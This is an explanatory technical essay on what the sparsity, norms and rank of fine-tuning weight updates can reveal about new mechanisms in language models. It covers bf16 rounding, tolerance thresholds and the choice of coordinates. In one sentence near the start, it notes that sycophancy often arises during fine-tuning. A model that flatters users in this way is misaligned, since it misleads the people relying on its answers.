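# What the sparsity, size and rank of fine-tuning updates can and cannot show about new mechanisms

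## What fine-tuning changes, and what would count as a new mechanism

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a neural network already trained on general data to a narrower purpose, such as holding a conversation, refusing dangerous requests or solving mathematics problems. For a language model, the earlier stage is called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous quantity of text. The result is called a base model. Developers mostly fine-tune it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers, or reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on rewards for its own outputs. Both methods usually keep the architecture the same and change some or all of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour.

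A fine-tuned model may score better because it works differently inside, or because it more readily uses what the base model already contained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) write in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that problematic behaviours such as sycophancy often arise during fine-tuning, and that understanding what changed inside the model might help developers detect them. Subtracting one set of weights from another is easier than analysing a network's internals, and several studies have drawn conclusions about those internals from a few numbers that summarise the difference in weights.

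### The update and four ways to summarise it

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* sets how much the *j*-th input contributes to the *i*-th output. If W is a weight matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the update is the entry-by-entry difference ΔW = W′ − W.

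Update sparsity is the fraction of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. If a 3 × 3 matrix receives an update with the rows (0.3, 0, 0), (0, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 0), seven of its nine weights are unchanged, so the update sparsity is 0.78. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to whole models, as one minus the fraction of weights that changed. High update sparsity does not mean that the fine-tuned model has many zero weights, because unchanged weights keep their original values.

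The Frobenius norm measures overall size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. This update multiplies the first coordinate of an input by 0.3, the second by 0.4 and the third by zero, so it stretches inputs along the second axis the most, and its spectral norm is 0.4. The factors 0.4, 0.3 and 0 are the matrix's singular values. Every matrix has singular values, but the directions associated with them usually do not line up with the axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here two, and equals the number of independent directions the update uses.

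These measures are only loosely related. Suppose a second update has all nine entries equal to 1/6. Its Frobenius norm is again 0.5, and its spectral norm is also 0.5. Its sparsity is zero because every weight changed, and its rank is one because it responds only to the sum of the three inputs and adds the same amount to each output. The first update is the smaller change by sparsity, the second is smaller by rank, and the two are equal by Frobenius norm.

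### The residual stream, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of two kinds of layers. Attention layers contain parallel units called heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector that runs through this stack as a residual stream, the sum of the initial vector for a word and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no processing; each layer reads from it through one or more matrices and adds its result back through another.

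The connection between two layers therefore depends on weights in both. Multiplying the output matrix of an earlier layer by an input matrix of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe the extent to which the later layer reads the earlier layer's output. So an update to one output matrix can change the connections to every later layer, even if the weights of those layers stay the same.

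The terms feature and circuit, as this field uses them, come from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the basic unit of a network is a feature, which they identified with a direction in a layer's activations, i.e. a weighted combination of its neurons' values for a given input. For example, the vision network InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different angle. A single neuron is not always a good unit. For example, one neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. The curve detectors, for instance, draw on earlier line detectors and simpler curve detectors, and later detectors for circles and spirals draw on the curve detectors. They presented these ideas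 as deliberately speculative.

Studies of language models often use a coarser unit. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network sufficient to produce a given behaviour. Its nodes are whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the causal dependencies between them. Such a circuit can keep the same heads while the features passing through them change. Two studies may also disagree about whether a circuit is new simply because one compared lists of heads and the other compared connections.

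### Four meanings of "new mechanism"

In the weakest sense, "a new mechanism" can mean an existing circuit that has become stronger or weaker. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, e.g. answering "apple" when asked what is in box F, after a text has put an apple there and other objects in other boxes. In the base model Llama-7B, they traced this ability to 72 attention heads, which pass along the position of the correct object. Goat-7B, a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, gets 82 per cent of answers correct, against 66 per cent for Llama-7B. Yet the same 72 heads, with all other heads disabled, recover 89 per cent of Goat-7B's performance, and each group of heads plays the same role as in Llama-7B.

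Fine-tuning can also connect existing features in a new way. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a reasoning model breaks off a line of thought, typically with the word "Wait", and tries another. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on text that a reasoning model had written, and computed a direction from its activations shortly before each backtracking point. Adding this direction to the residual stream of the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not induce backtracking. So the feature existed before fine-tuning but was not yet linked to the behaviour. Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model, and they regard the direction as just one component of the mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) similarly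 reports that the direction through which chat models refuse harmful requests appears in their base models to a similar degree.

The claim that fine-tuning created a new feature is stronger, since it requires a direction that the base model did not represent at all. Minder and colleagues searched for such features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a tool that learns one shared dictionary of features for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. Some of the chat-specific features they found respond to false information, and others respond to personal questions. But the standard form of the method also labelled many features as unique to the chat model when the base model's activations contained them too, so a feature with that label may not be new.

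The strongest kind of new mechanism is a new algorithm, a different procedure for getting from input to output. Such procedures can look unlike human ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) by a strategy based on Fourier transforms, where a person might carry digits. The clearest case of fine-tuning adding an algorithm is when researchers put it there on purpose. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distilled known algorithms into the pretrained model GPT-2-large, using a training objective that includes a term for the algorithm itself. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model without that term. They expected it to solve the tasks too, but couldn't guarantee which mechanism it would use.

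Models can also learn an algorithm without such help. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models trained or fine-tuned to follow objects through a series of rearrangements learned one of two procedures. One combines the rearrangements in groups. The other first uses parity (whether the total number of swaps is odd or even) to rule out some final arrangements, then combines the rearrangements in the same way. It is less clear that these procedures were new to the pretrained models, and the paper notes that such models sometimes reuse circuits when fine-tuned on related tasks.

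Researchers draw the line between reuse and novelty in different places. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the entity-tracking circuit again in Goat-7B, they found 175 heads, roughly a superset of the original 72, but concluded that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism because the procedure had stayed the same. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks on which the base models did poorly. They found that connections changed two to three times as much as nodes, and described the result as a new circuit. Ward and colleagues describe a single result in both ways, saying that fine-tuning "repurposes" old representations to form "new behavioral circuits". Their finding counts as reuse if we compare features but as novelty if we compare connections, so a claim of reuse has to specify whether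 it rules out new features, new connections or both.

### From weights to mechanisms, step by step

The inference from weight statistics to mechanisms has three steps:

1. The update is sparse, small or low-rank.
2. So fine-tuning changed little in the model.
3. So the fine-tuned model reuses the circuits of the base model.

The argument's starting point is reasonable. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining, so Minder and colleagues expect its effects to be limited in scope, although they add that conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing capabilities "remains elusive". But each step of the argument needs an unstated premise.

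Step 1 is a measurement, and it relies on the premise that the result reflects what training did. But the result can also depend on the number format of the stored weights, the threshold below which a difference counts as zero, and the choice of coordinate axes.

The move to step 2 rests on the assumption that small changes to a model's weights make only small changes to its computations. For sparsity, the assumption is that the unchanged weights perform most of the relevant computation and that the few changed weights do not redirect it. For a small norm, it is that a small change in the weights cannot greatly change the model's behaviour or internal workings. For low rank, it is that an update confined to few directions affects few computations.

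Step 3 also assumes that a small change cannot contain a new mechanism. A toy example casts doubt on this. Suppose a 3×3 matrix maps three input features to three output features, and the entry linking the third input to the first output is zero in the base model. An update that sets only this entry to 0.1 has a sparsity of 0.89, a Frobenius norm and a spectral norm of 0.1, and a rank of one. The update is small by every measure, yet it creates a new connection. In real networks, single inputs and outputs rarely correspond to single features, and a connection this weak might make no practical difference. But we cannot rule out a new mechanism from these statistics alone. Even an update too small to contain a new algorithm may still let existing features drive new behaviour.

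Published work does make the inference, generally with some hedging. Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after RL and found 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after SFT. They say this supports earlier findings that RL preserves the pretrained model's abilities better than SFT, "possibly by updating substantially fewer parameters". This claim is about abilities, so it stops short of step 3, but it relies on the same inference from few changed weights to little change in the model.

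Two of their results complicate that link. The sparse updates were nearly full-rank, with an average rank above 99 per cent of the maximum in each of the four models for which they report it. Reading high sparsity as a sign of reuse and high rank as a sign of novelty would therefore give opposite answers for the same update. Sparsity also depended heavily on the training data. SFT on selected answers from the model itself left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO, a preference-training method that they count as RL, changed more than 90 per cent when the data were far from the model's own outputs. Training on familiar data could therefore both protect old abilities and leave most weights unchanged, without one causing the other.

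Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, come closer to the full argument because they examined activations as well as weights. They compared medical language models with the general models they were derived from. The weights had consistently high cosine similarity, and the researchers took this to suggest that fine-tuning modifies only a small subset of the representation space. The sets of active neurons also differed little, and activation-patching experiments indicated that corresponding regions of the two models have similar functions. They argue that the results together indicate "only marginal changes".

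The weight comparison is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and that angle is small whenever the update is small relative to the original weights. An update one tenth the size of W and at right angles to it still leaves a similarity of 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. A high similarity therefore mostly reflects the update's small relative size, whatever the update contains.

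Later in the same study, Tanwar and colleagues computed how much of each update lies within the leading directions of the original matrix. The average share was 0.75 to 0.99 for attention matrices, but only 0.20 to 0.46 for two of the three MLP matrices, the ones that determine which features the layer activates and expands. They conclude that fine-tuning writes new directions mainly into the MLP layers. The same kind of fine-tuning therefore looks like a marginal change by one weight statistic and a source of new directions by another. Neither statistic identifies a feature or a circuit, and a direction that is new to one matrix may correspond to something the base model already represented elsewhere.

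## How number formats make an update look sparse

An update's measured sparsity depends on how close two stored numbers must be to count as equal. To allow for limited numerical precision, Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after fine-tuning differed by at most 0.00001 (10⁻⁵). Using this rule, they measured sparsity of 68.5 to 96 per cent for RL and 6 to 15 per cent for SFT. Even after more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86 per cent of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, were unchanged. In the two models they examined layer by layer, nearly every matrix had a sparse update, so the unchanged weights were spread through the network. They concluded that RL trains a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights "effectively inert".

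Researchers have since traced much of this sparsity to the number format in which computers store the weights.

### How rounding removes a small change

All the models in that study used bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. The gaps between the values it can store grow with the size of the number, and between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ each gap is 2ᵉ⁻⁷. The computer rounds each result to the nearest storable value, so adding less than half a gap to a stored weight leaves it unchanged.

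A weight of 0.01 lies between 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) and 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156). In that range, the gap between neighbouring stored values is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. If training adds 0.00002, which is less than half the gap, the result rounds back to the original value. For a weight of 0.001, the gap is only about 0.000008, so the same 0.00002 moves the weight by three gaps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, calculate that a change must reach roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight's size to change the stored value.

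Single steps of RL are usually smaller than that. Developers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimiser that uses each weight's gradient, which measures how the training objective would respond to a small change in that weight. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its typical size, so each step is roughly as large as the learning rate, a setting the developer chooses, whether the gradients are large or small. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for RL, a single step usually changes a weight's bf16 value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the weights of five language models and found that about 95 to 98 per cent were larger than this.

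Whether these small steps are lost for good depends on the training set-up. Many frameworks keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer gaps. They add each step to these master weights and round to bf16 only when they run the model, so small steps can accumulate. Eleven steps of 0.000003 in the same direction add up to 0.000033, enough to move a weight of 0.01 to the next bf16 value. Steps in alternating directions cancel out. Without master weights, rounding removes each of the eleven steps separately, and the weight never moves.

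### What the tolerance hides

The fixed tolerance raises the count of unchanged weights further. For weights above about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ misses no changes. For smaller weights, it can hide real changes. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which counts as unchanged even though it moves by about 134 gaps between neighbouring bf16 values.

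In an appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues, the effect of the tolerance varies between models. Their highest figure, 96 per cent of weights unchanged at the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁵, is for Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the preference method KTO. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ the figure falls to 71.8 per cent, so about six in seven of the weights that changed had moved by less than 10⁻⁵. For a DeepSeek mathematics model, the same change in tolerance lowers the figure only from 68.5 to 68.1 per cent. Another model has only 53.2 per cent of its weights unchanged at the usual tolerance, well below the bottom of the headline range.

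### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. They fine-tuned a model in full, noted which weights had changed, then trained again from the same starting point with the same data and settings, allowing only those weights to move. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. The partly frozen models did at least as well as the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 per cent on the tests for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 per cent on mathematics problems for PRIME. For DPO, 94.0 per cent of the weights matched those of the fully trained model to within 10⁻⁵, and for PRIME 90.5 per cent did. All of them matched to within 10⁻⁴.

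Matches of 94.0 per cent for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME are substantial, but less striking than they look, because the starting model already matches the fully trained one on every weight that training leaves unchanged. In the released DPO and PRIME models, that was 81.4 and 77.0 per cent of the weights. If the runs in this experiment were about as sparse, training the subnetwork alone closed roughly two thirds of the remaining gap for DPO and three fifths for PRIME.

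The perfect match at 10⁻⁴ is harder to interpret. If hardly any weight moved that far during full training, the untrained starting model would pass the same test. The appendix on tolerances stops at 10⁻⁵, so it doesn't show how many weights moved further than 10⁻⁴. As a rough guide, both runs used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, at which an optimiser such as Adam needs about 200 full-sized steps in the same direction to move a weight by 10⁻⁴. The match does give some information about large weights. Above about 0.016, neighbouring bf16 values are more than 10⁻⁴ apart, so two bf16 models that agree within this tolerance store exactly the same value. But many of those large weights may have kept their starting value in both models.

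The test scores are better evidence than the matching weights. They show that the model can learn the task with the other weights frozen. We should expect this if the other changes were mostly too small to register in bf16, since such changes barely affect what the model computes. The experiment doesn't distinguish old mechanisms from new ones, because changing the selected weights could be enough to build a new circuit or strengthen an old one.

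### Training with less rounding

If rounding causes the sparsity, a more precise number format should remove it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32 and got models with identical performance but no sparsity in their updates. So the same training can produce the same ability through a sparse update or a dense one. They compared performance rather than circuits, so the two versions may still work differently inside. But it seems unlikely that storing more digits would determine whether training reuses a mechanism or builds a new one.

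Zhu and colleagues tested the same explanation by keeping bf16 but raising the learning rate, so that more of the updates would be large enough to register. Most of the sparsity disappeared. They also dropped the fixed tolerance and counted a weight as unchanged only if its bf16 values before and after training were identical. By this count, RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged in the models they examined, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. The lowest RL figures come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of tasks.

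RL updates are therefore still sparser than SFT updates under a better count. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since the SFT models used the same format. Step size probably accounts for part of the difference. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL typically uses smaller learning rates than SFT because large changes destabilise it; in their own experiments, RL became unstable above a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The training data may also affect how many changes are lost to rounding. SFT, too, gives a sparse update when the model trains on its own selected answers. When a model already assigns the training text a high probability, successive gradients may point in opposing directions more often, so that their steps cancel before they add up to a visible change. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the effect of the data with the effect of the format.

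Other kinds of fine-tuning can look just as sparse. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on material such as instructions, Wikipedia articles and code. The first runs stored the weights in bf16, and 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded the resulting updates as artefacts and replaced the runs with ones that kept the weights in float32. In the new runs, at most about 0.001 per cent of the weights stayed the same.

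Altaf also measured the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open model that went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. The SFT update was 9.8 per cent of the size of the original weights. The DPO and RL updates were each less than half a per cent, and 39 and 52 per cent of their entries, respectively, were exactly zero. We would expect this from rounding, because a smaller update leaves more weights short of the next bf16 value. Sparsity in bf16 is therefore partly a measure of size, so a study that finds an update both sparse and small shouldn't count those findings as two independent pieces of evidence for reuse.

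### One step and a whole run

Miahi and Belilovsky measured gradients and found that, at each step of RL, about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 per cent kept the same bf16 value. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that 72 per cent of the weights in a PRIME run never received an update, but this does not show that the gradients for those weights were zero.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the float32 master weights of a 30-billion-parameter model with their bf16 copies during five kinds of RL training. On average, a single step changed 99.4 to 99.7 per cent of the master weights, but only 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the weights after rounding to bf16. In one of these runs, 2.4 per cent of the weights changed in FP16, which has smaller gaps between values than bf16 for most weights, and 0.07 per cent changed in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format.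 The sparsity of that run's updates, meaning the share of weights left unchanged, therefore ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent, depending only on the format.

These figures are for single steps, so they aren't comparable with those that Mukherjee and colleagues found over whole runs. If each step changed 0.6 per cent of the weights, chosen at random each time, about 45 per cent would have changed at least once after 100 steps. In practice, the share grows more slowly because the same weights tend to change again. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had changed in an earlier step. Weights can also return to their original value. In a PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, the sparsity relative to the starting model fell at first and then levelled off at around 80 per cent.

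An update can be sparse at each step but not over the whole run. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Several popular recipes fine-tune these models in bf16 without master weights. In Singh's own runs of this kind, rounding erased at least 79 per cent of the updates at every step that Singh checked. Yet in 40 published models fine-tuned by other people, a median of only 22 per cent of the weights were unchanged from the original. Hu and colleagues and Miahi and Belilovsky measured per-step sparsity because it matters to engineers who have to send new weights between machines after every step. Sparsity over the whole run is the relevant measure for claims about what fine-tuning did to a model.

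Singh also found that rounding can badly hurt performance, which it did not do in the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. At a low learning rate, a robot model with all its trained weights in bf16 succeeded in 0.1 per cent of attempts at simulated tasks, against 49.3 per cent for the same model with a float32 master copy. A likely reason the two experiments disagree is that Singh's bf16 model had no master copy in which small steps could accumulate, but the models and training methods also differed. Nearly unchanged weights can therefore mean that the model failed to learn, rather than that it learned by reusing what it had.

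### The case for a real pattern behind the sparsity

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes RL updates look sparse, but argue that it only amplifies a real and repeatable bias in where the updates land. They point out that the RL framework they used keeps the optimiser's running averages in float32, so a weight's stored value changes if its small steps keep adding up in one direction. The pattern of changed weights should therefore carry some information about the training.

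Their main evidence is the overlap between runs. They took five models that different teams had trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, using different data and algorithms. They then compared which weights had changed in one of the middle layers. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. The average was about 0.58, against about 0.43 expected by chance. If each run changes 60 per cent of the weights, this means that about 73 per cent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60 per cent by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices.

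Mukherjee and colleagues had found similar overlaps. When they varied the random seed, the data and the algorithm all at once, 59.1 per cent of the weights that changed under DPO also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0 per cent expected by chance.

To explain the bias, Zhu and colleagues propose that an RL update passes through three "gates".

The first gate limits the size of each step. RL trains on the model's own outputs and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so a single step changes the output probabilities only slightly. They measure this change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. Suppose a step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, and the outputs have a sensitivity of at least μ to every direction in which the weights move. For small steps, the norm of the weight change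 is then at most about √(2K/μ). They argue that a similar limit applies even if the training objective has no explicit KL penalty. This fits an earlier test by Mukherjee and colleagues, in which removing the penalty barely changed the sparsity (68.8 per cent without it, 69.8 per cent with it).

The second gate determines where the step goes. According to Zhu and colleagues, the structure of the pretrained weights directs RL updates away from each matrix's leading singular directions, along which it stretches its inputs the most, and towards directions where the outputs are less sensitive. This is in some tension with the first gate, because a low sensitivity μ loosens the limit on the step. But their measurements support the general picture. RL barely rotated the leading directions, while SFT rotated them considerably more. RL updates also tended to fall outside what they call principal weights,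 the largest entries that remain after reducing a matrix to its leading directions. When they rotated the coordinates of some layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap between runs in those layers fell to chance.

The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the small updates that fall outside the favoured regions.

Part of this pattern could come from the third gate alone. Runs from the same starting model begin with the same large and small weights, and an update of a given size is more likely to survive rounding in a small weight. Two runs would therefore overlap more than chance even if their updates had no preferred location before rounding. The chance figure of 0.43 assumes that the changed weights in each run fall at random, so it doesn't account for this effect. Rounding could also explain why updates appear to avoid principal weights, since these tend to be large.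 Zhu and colleagues found that the principal weights that did change were mostly ones with small values. Measuring the overlap in float32, or only among weights of similar size, would better separate the effect of rounding from a preference for certain locations.

One experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives more direct support because it intervenes in training. They ran RL while allowing only non-principal and small weights to change, about 70 per cent of the total. The model closely followed ordinary RL throughout training and reached a similar accuracy. When they trained only the principal weights, half of the total, the model fell well behind. Rounding may have contributed to this gap, because a model that can change only its large weights needs more steps before any change shows up in bf16.

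If the bias is real and RL leaves the leading directions of the weight matrices mostly intact, computations that depend on those directions are more likely to survive. This modestly supports the idea that RL preserves old mechanisms, but it is much weaker evidence about whether RL adds new ones. The five runs changed similar sets of weights although some had trained on mathematics, some on code and some on a mixture of tasks, so the shared locations are better evidence about the starting model than about what each run learned. A preference for small weights might also appear if RL were building new connections, since a connection that the base model lacks can correspond to a weight near zero, as in the toy matrix of the previous section. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which features each changed weight connects, which we can't learn from its position in the matrix.

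## Why sparsity depends on the coordinates in which weights are written

Counting changed weights would have another weakness even if computers stored every digit, because the count depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written. The entries of a weight matrix describe its operation in a particular basis, meaning one set of axes for the inputs and another for the outputs. Choosing different axes changes the entries but not the operation, so the same update can alter a few entries or all of them, depending on the axes.

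### One update in two sets of coordinates

A 2 × 2 update ΔW with rows (0.2, 0) and (0, 0) adds 0.2 times the first input to the first output and does nothing else. Three of its four entries are zero, so its update sparsity is 0.75. If we rotate both the input and output axes by 45 degrees, the same update becomes RΔWRᵀ, where R is the rotation matrix with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Its rows are now (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), so all four entries are nonzero and the update sparsity is zero.

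The Frobenius norm is still 0.2, since √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, and the rank is still one, because the two rows are identical. Rotations preserve lengths, so they leave the singular values of any matrix unchanged, and the singular values determine its Frobenius norm, spectral norm and rank. The compression method in *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) relies on the fact that rotations don't change the Frobenius norm.

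Rotation can also make a dense update sparse. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, stretching each one by a singular value. If we use these directions as the axes, the singular values lie on the diagonal and every other entry is zero. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, of which 4,096 lie on the diagonal. So we can write any update of this size with at least 99.97 per cent zeros, even if it has full rank and changes every weight in the original coordinates.

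Choosing axes that make an update sparse works for one matrix at a time, but not for a whole transformer. All the matrices that read from the residual stream or write to it share its axes, so we can't choose the best axes for each one separately. Diagonalising a single 4096 × 4096 update takes two separate rotations, which together have as many adjustable angles as there are off-diagonal entries to remove. One rotation of the residual stream has half as many angles, and it would have to make the updates to hundreds of matrices sparse.

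Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit when they developed *SliceGPT*, which compresses language models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices. They wanted to rotate each block's signals differently because the signals were not aligned across blocks. To keep the model's outputs the same, they had to add a matrix to the residual connection between blocks, which changes the architecture.

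Sparsity is much easier to destroy than to create. A random rotation of the residual stream mixes each changed weight with thousands of unchanged ones, so a sparse update almost always becomes dense. So if a real update is sparse in the model's own coordinates, something about training must have acted on those coordinates in particular.

### Which rewritings leave a transformer's function intact

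A function-preserving change is a change of weights that leaves every output of the model the same. Transformers allow several kinds.

The simplest change of coordinates is reordering. If we swap two neurons in an MLP, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the layer computes the same result. As *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out, we can choose a new order for each MLP independently. We can also swap whole attention heads, which *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes as merely relabelling them. In models where several heads share the same keys and values, we have to move the heads in groups.

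The second kind is a rotation of the whole residual stream. If every matrix that writes to the stream rotates its output, and every matrix that reads from it first reverses the rotation, the two cancel out. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must share the same rotation. The normalisation steps between layers complicate this. RMSNorm, the common version, divides the vector by its length, which rotation doesn't affect, but then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which depends on the axes. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore absorb the gains into the next matrix before rotating. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out one direction, so we first have to convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm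 by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

Both steps work in practice. SliceGPT removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B after rotation, and the model kept 99 per cent of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to store a model's weights and activations in 4 bits each. The activations of Llama-2 have a few very large coordinates, which make them difficult to store in so few bits. Rotation spreads these outliers over all the coordinates without changing the output.

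Attention heads allow a third kind of change of coordinates. A head uses a value matrix, W_V, to map the residual stream into a small internal space, often of about 128 dimensions, and an output matrix, W_O, to map the result back. We can multiply W_V by any invertible matrix M without changing the head's output if we also multiply W_O by M⁻¹, because W_O M⁻¹ M W_V = W_O W_V. M can stretch the internal space as well as rotate it. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the head's output determines only the product of the two matrices.

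A similar freedom exists between the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to. Rotary position embeddings narrow this freedom because they rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. QuaRot therefore rotates queries and keys while the model runs instead of building the rotation into the weights.

We can also rescale some of an MLP's weights without changing its output. With the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, we can double the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) notes this symmetry. The gated MLPs in many recent models compute two linear projections of the input, apply the activation function to one, and multiply the results elementwise. There, we can double a neuron's weights in the projection without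 the activation function and halve its output weights, whatever the activation function is.

The table below shows which statistics of the update stay the same when we apply one of these changes to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. It includes the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm and is low when a few directions dominate the update. For changes inside a head, the entries refer to that head's matrices.

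| Change made to both models | Update sparsity | Frobenius and spectral norms | Rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons or heads | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate the residual stream, with gains already absorbed | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate the space between value and output matrices | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Double a value matrix and halve the output matrix | Same | Change | Same | Same |
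| Scale individual neurons by different factors | Same | Change | Same | Changes |
| Apply any other invertible change between value and output matrices | Usually changes | Usually change | Same | Usually changes |

Rank is the only statistic that is unchanged in every row of the table. The entries for sparsity under scaling assume that a weight counts as unchanged only if it matches its old value exactly. With a fixed tolerance such as 10⁻⁵, scaling can also affect the count, because doubling a matrix can push small changes over the threshold. If fine-tuning alters only one gain, absorbing that gain into the next matrix makes a whole column count as changed.

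Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotates the leading singular directions and tends to avoid principal weights. The first finding stays the same after any rotation of both models, but the second depends on the axes, because rotation changes which entries are largest.

### When only the fine-tuned model changes coordinates

The table assumes that both models undergo the same change. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it changes only the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning only doubled a head's value matrix and halved its output matrix. The updates would be ΔW_V = W_V and ΔW_O = −½W_O. Every nonzero weight in both matrices would change, and each update would have the same rank as the original matrix, which is normally full. The updates' Frobenius norms would be 100 and 50 per cent of those of the original weights, or about ten and five times the relative size of the SFT update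 that Altaf measured in OLMo 2.

This change leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, with the same heads and the same connections, even though the head looks thoroughly rebuilt by every statistic. Rounding doesn't alter this result, because doubling or halving a bf16 number normally changes only its exponent. Randomly rotating the residual stream of only the fine-tuned model would produce an even larger update, about 1.4 times the size of the original weights. Rank stays the same when we rewrite both models in the same way, but a high-rank update can still arise without any change in function.

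Real fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such an extreme case. Doubling one matrix and halving the other does not change the outputs, so the gradient of the training objective has no component in that direction. Plain gradient descent with small steps would barely move that way. Adam can move further that way because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight, but the drift may be slight over a short run.

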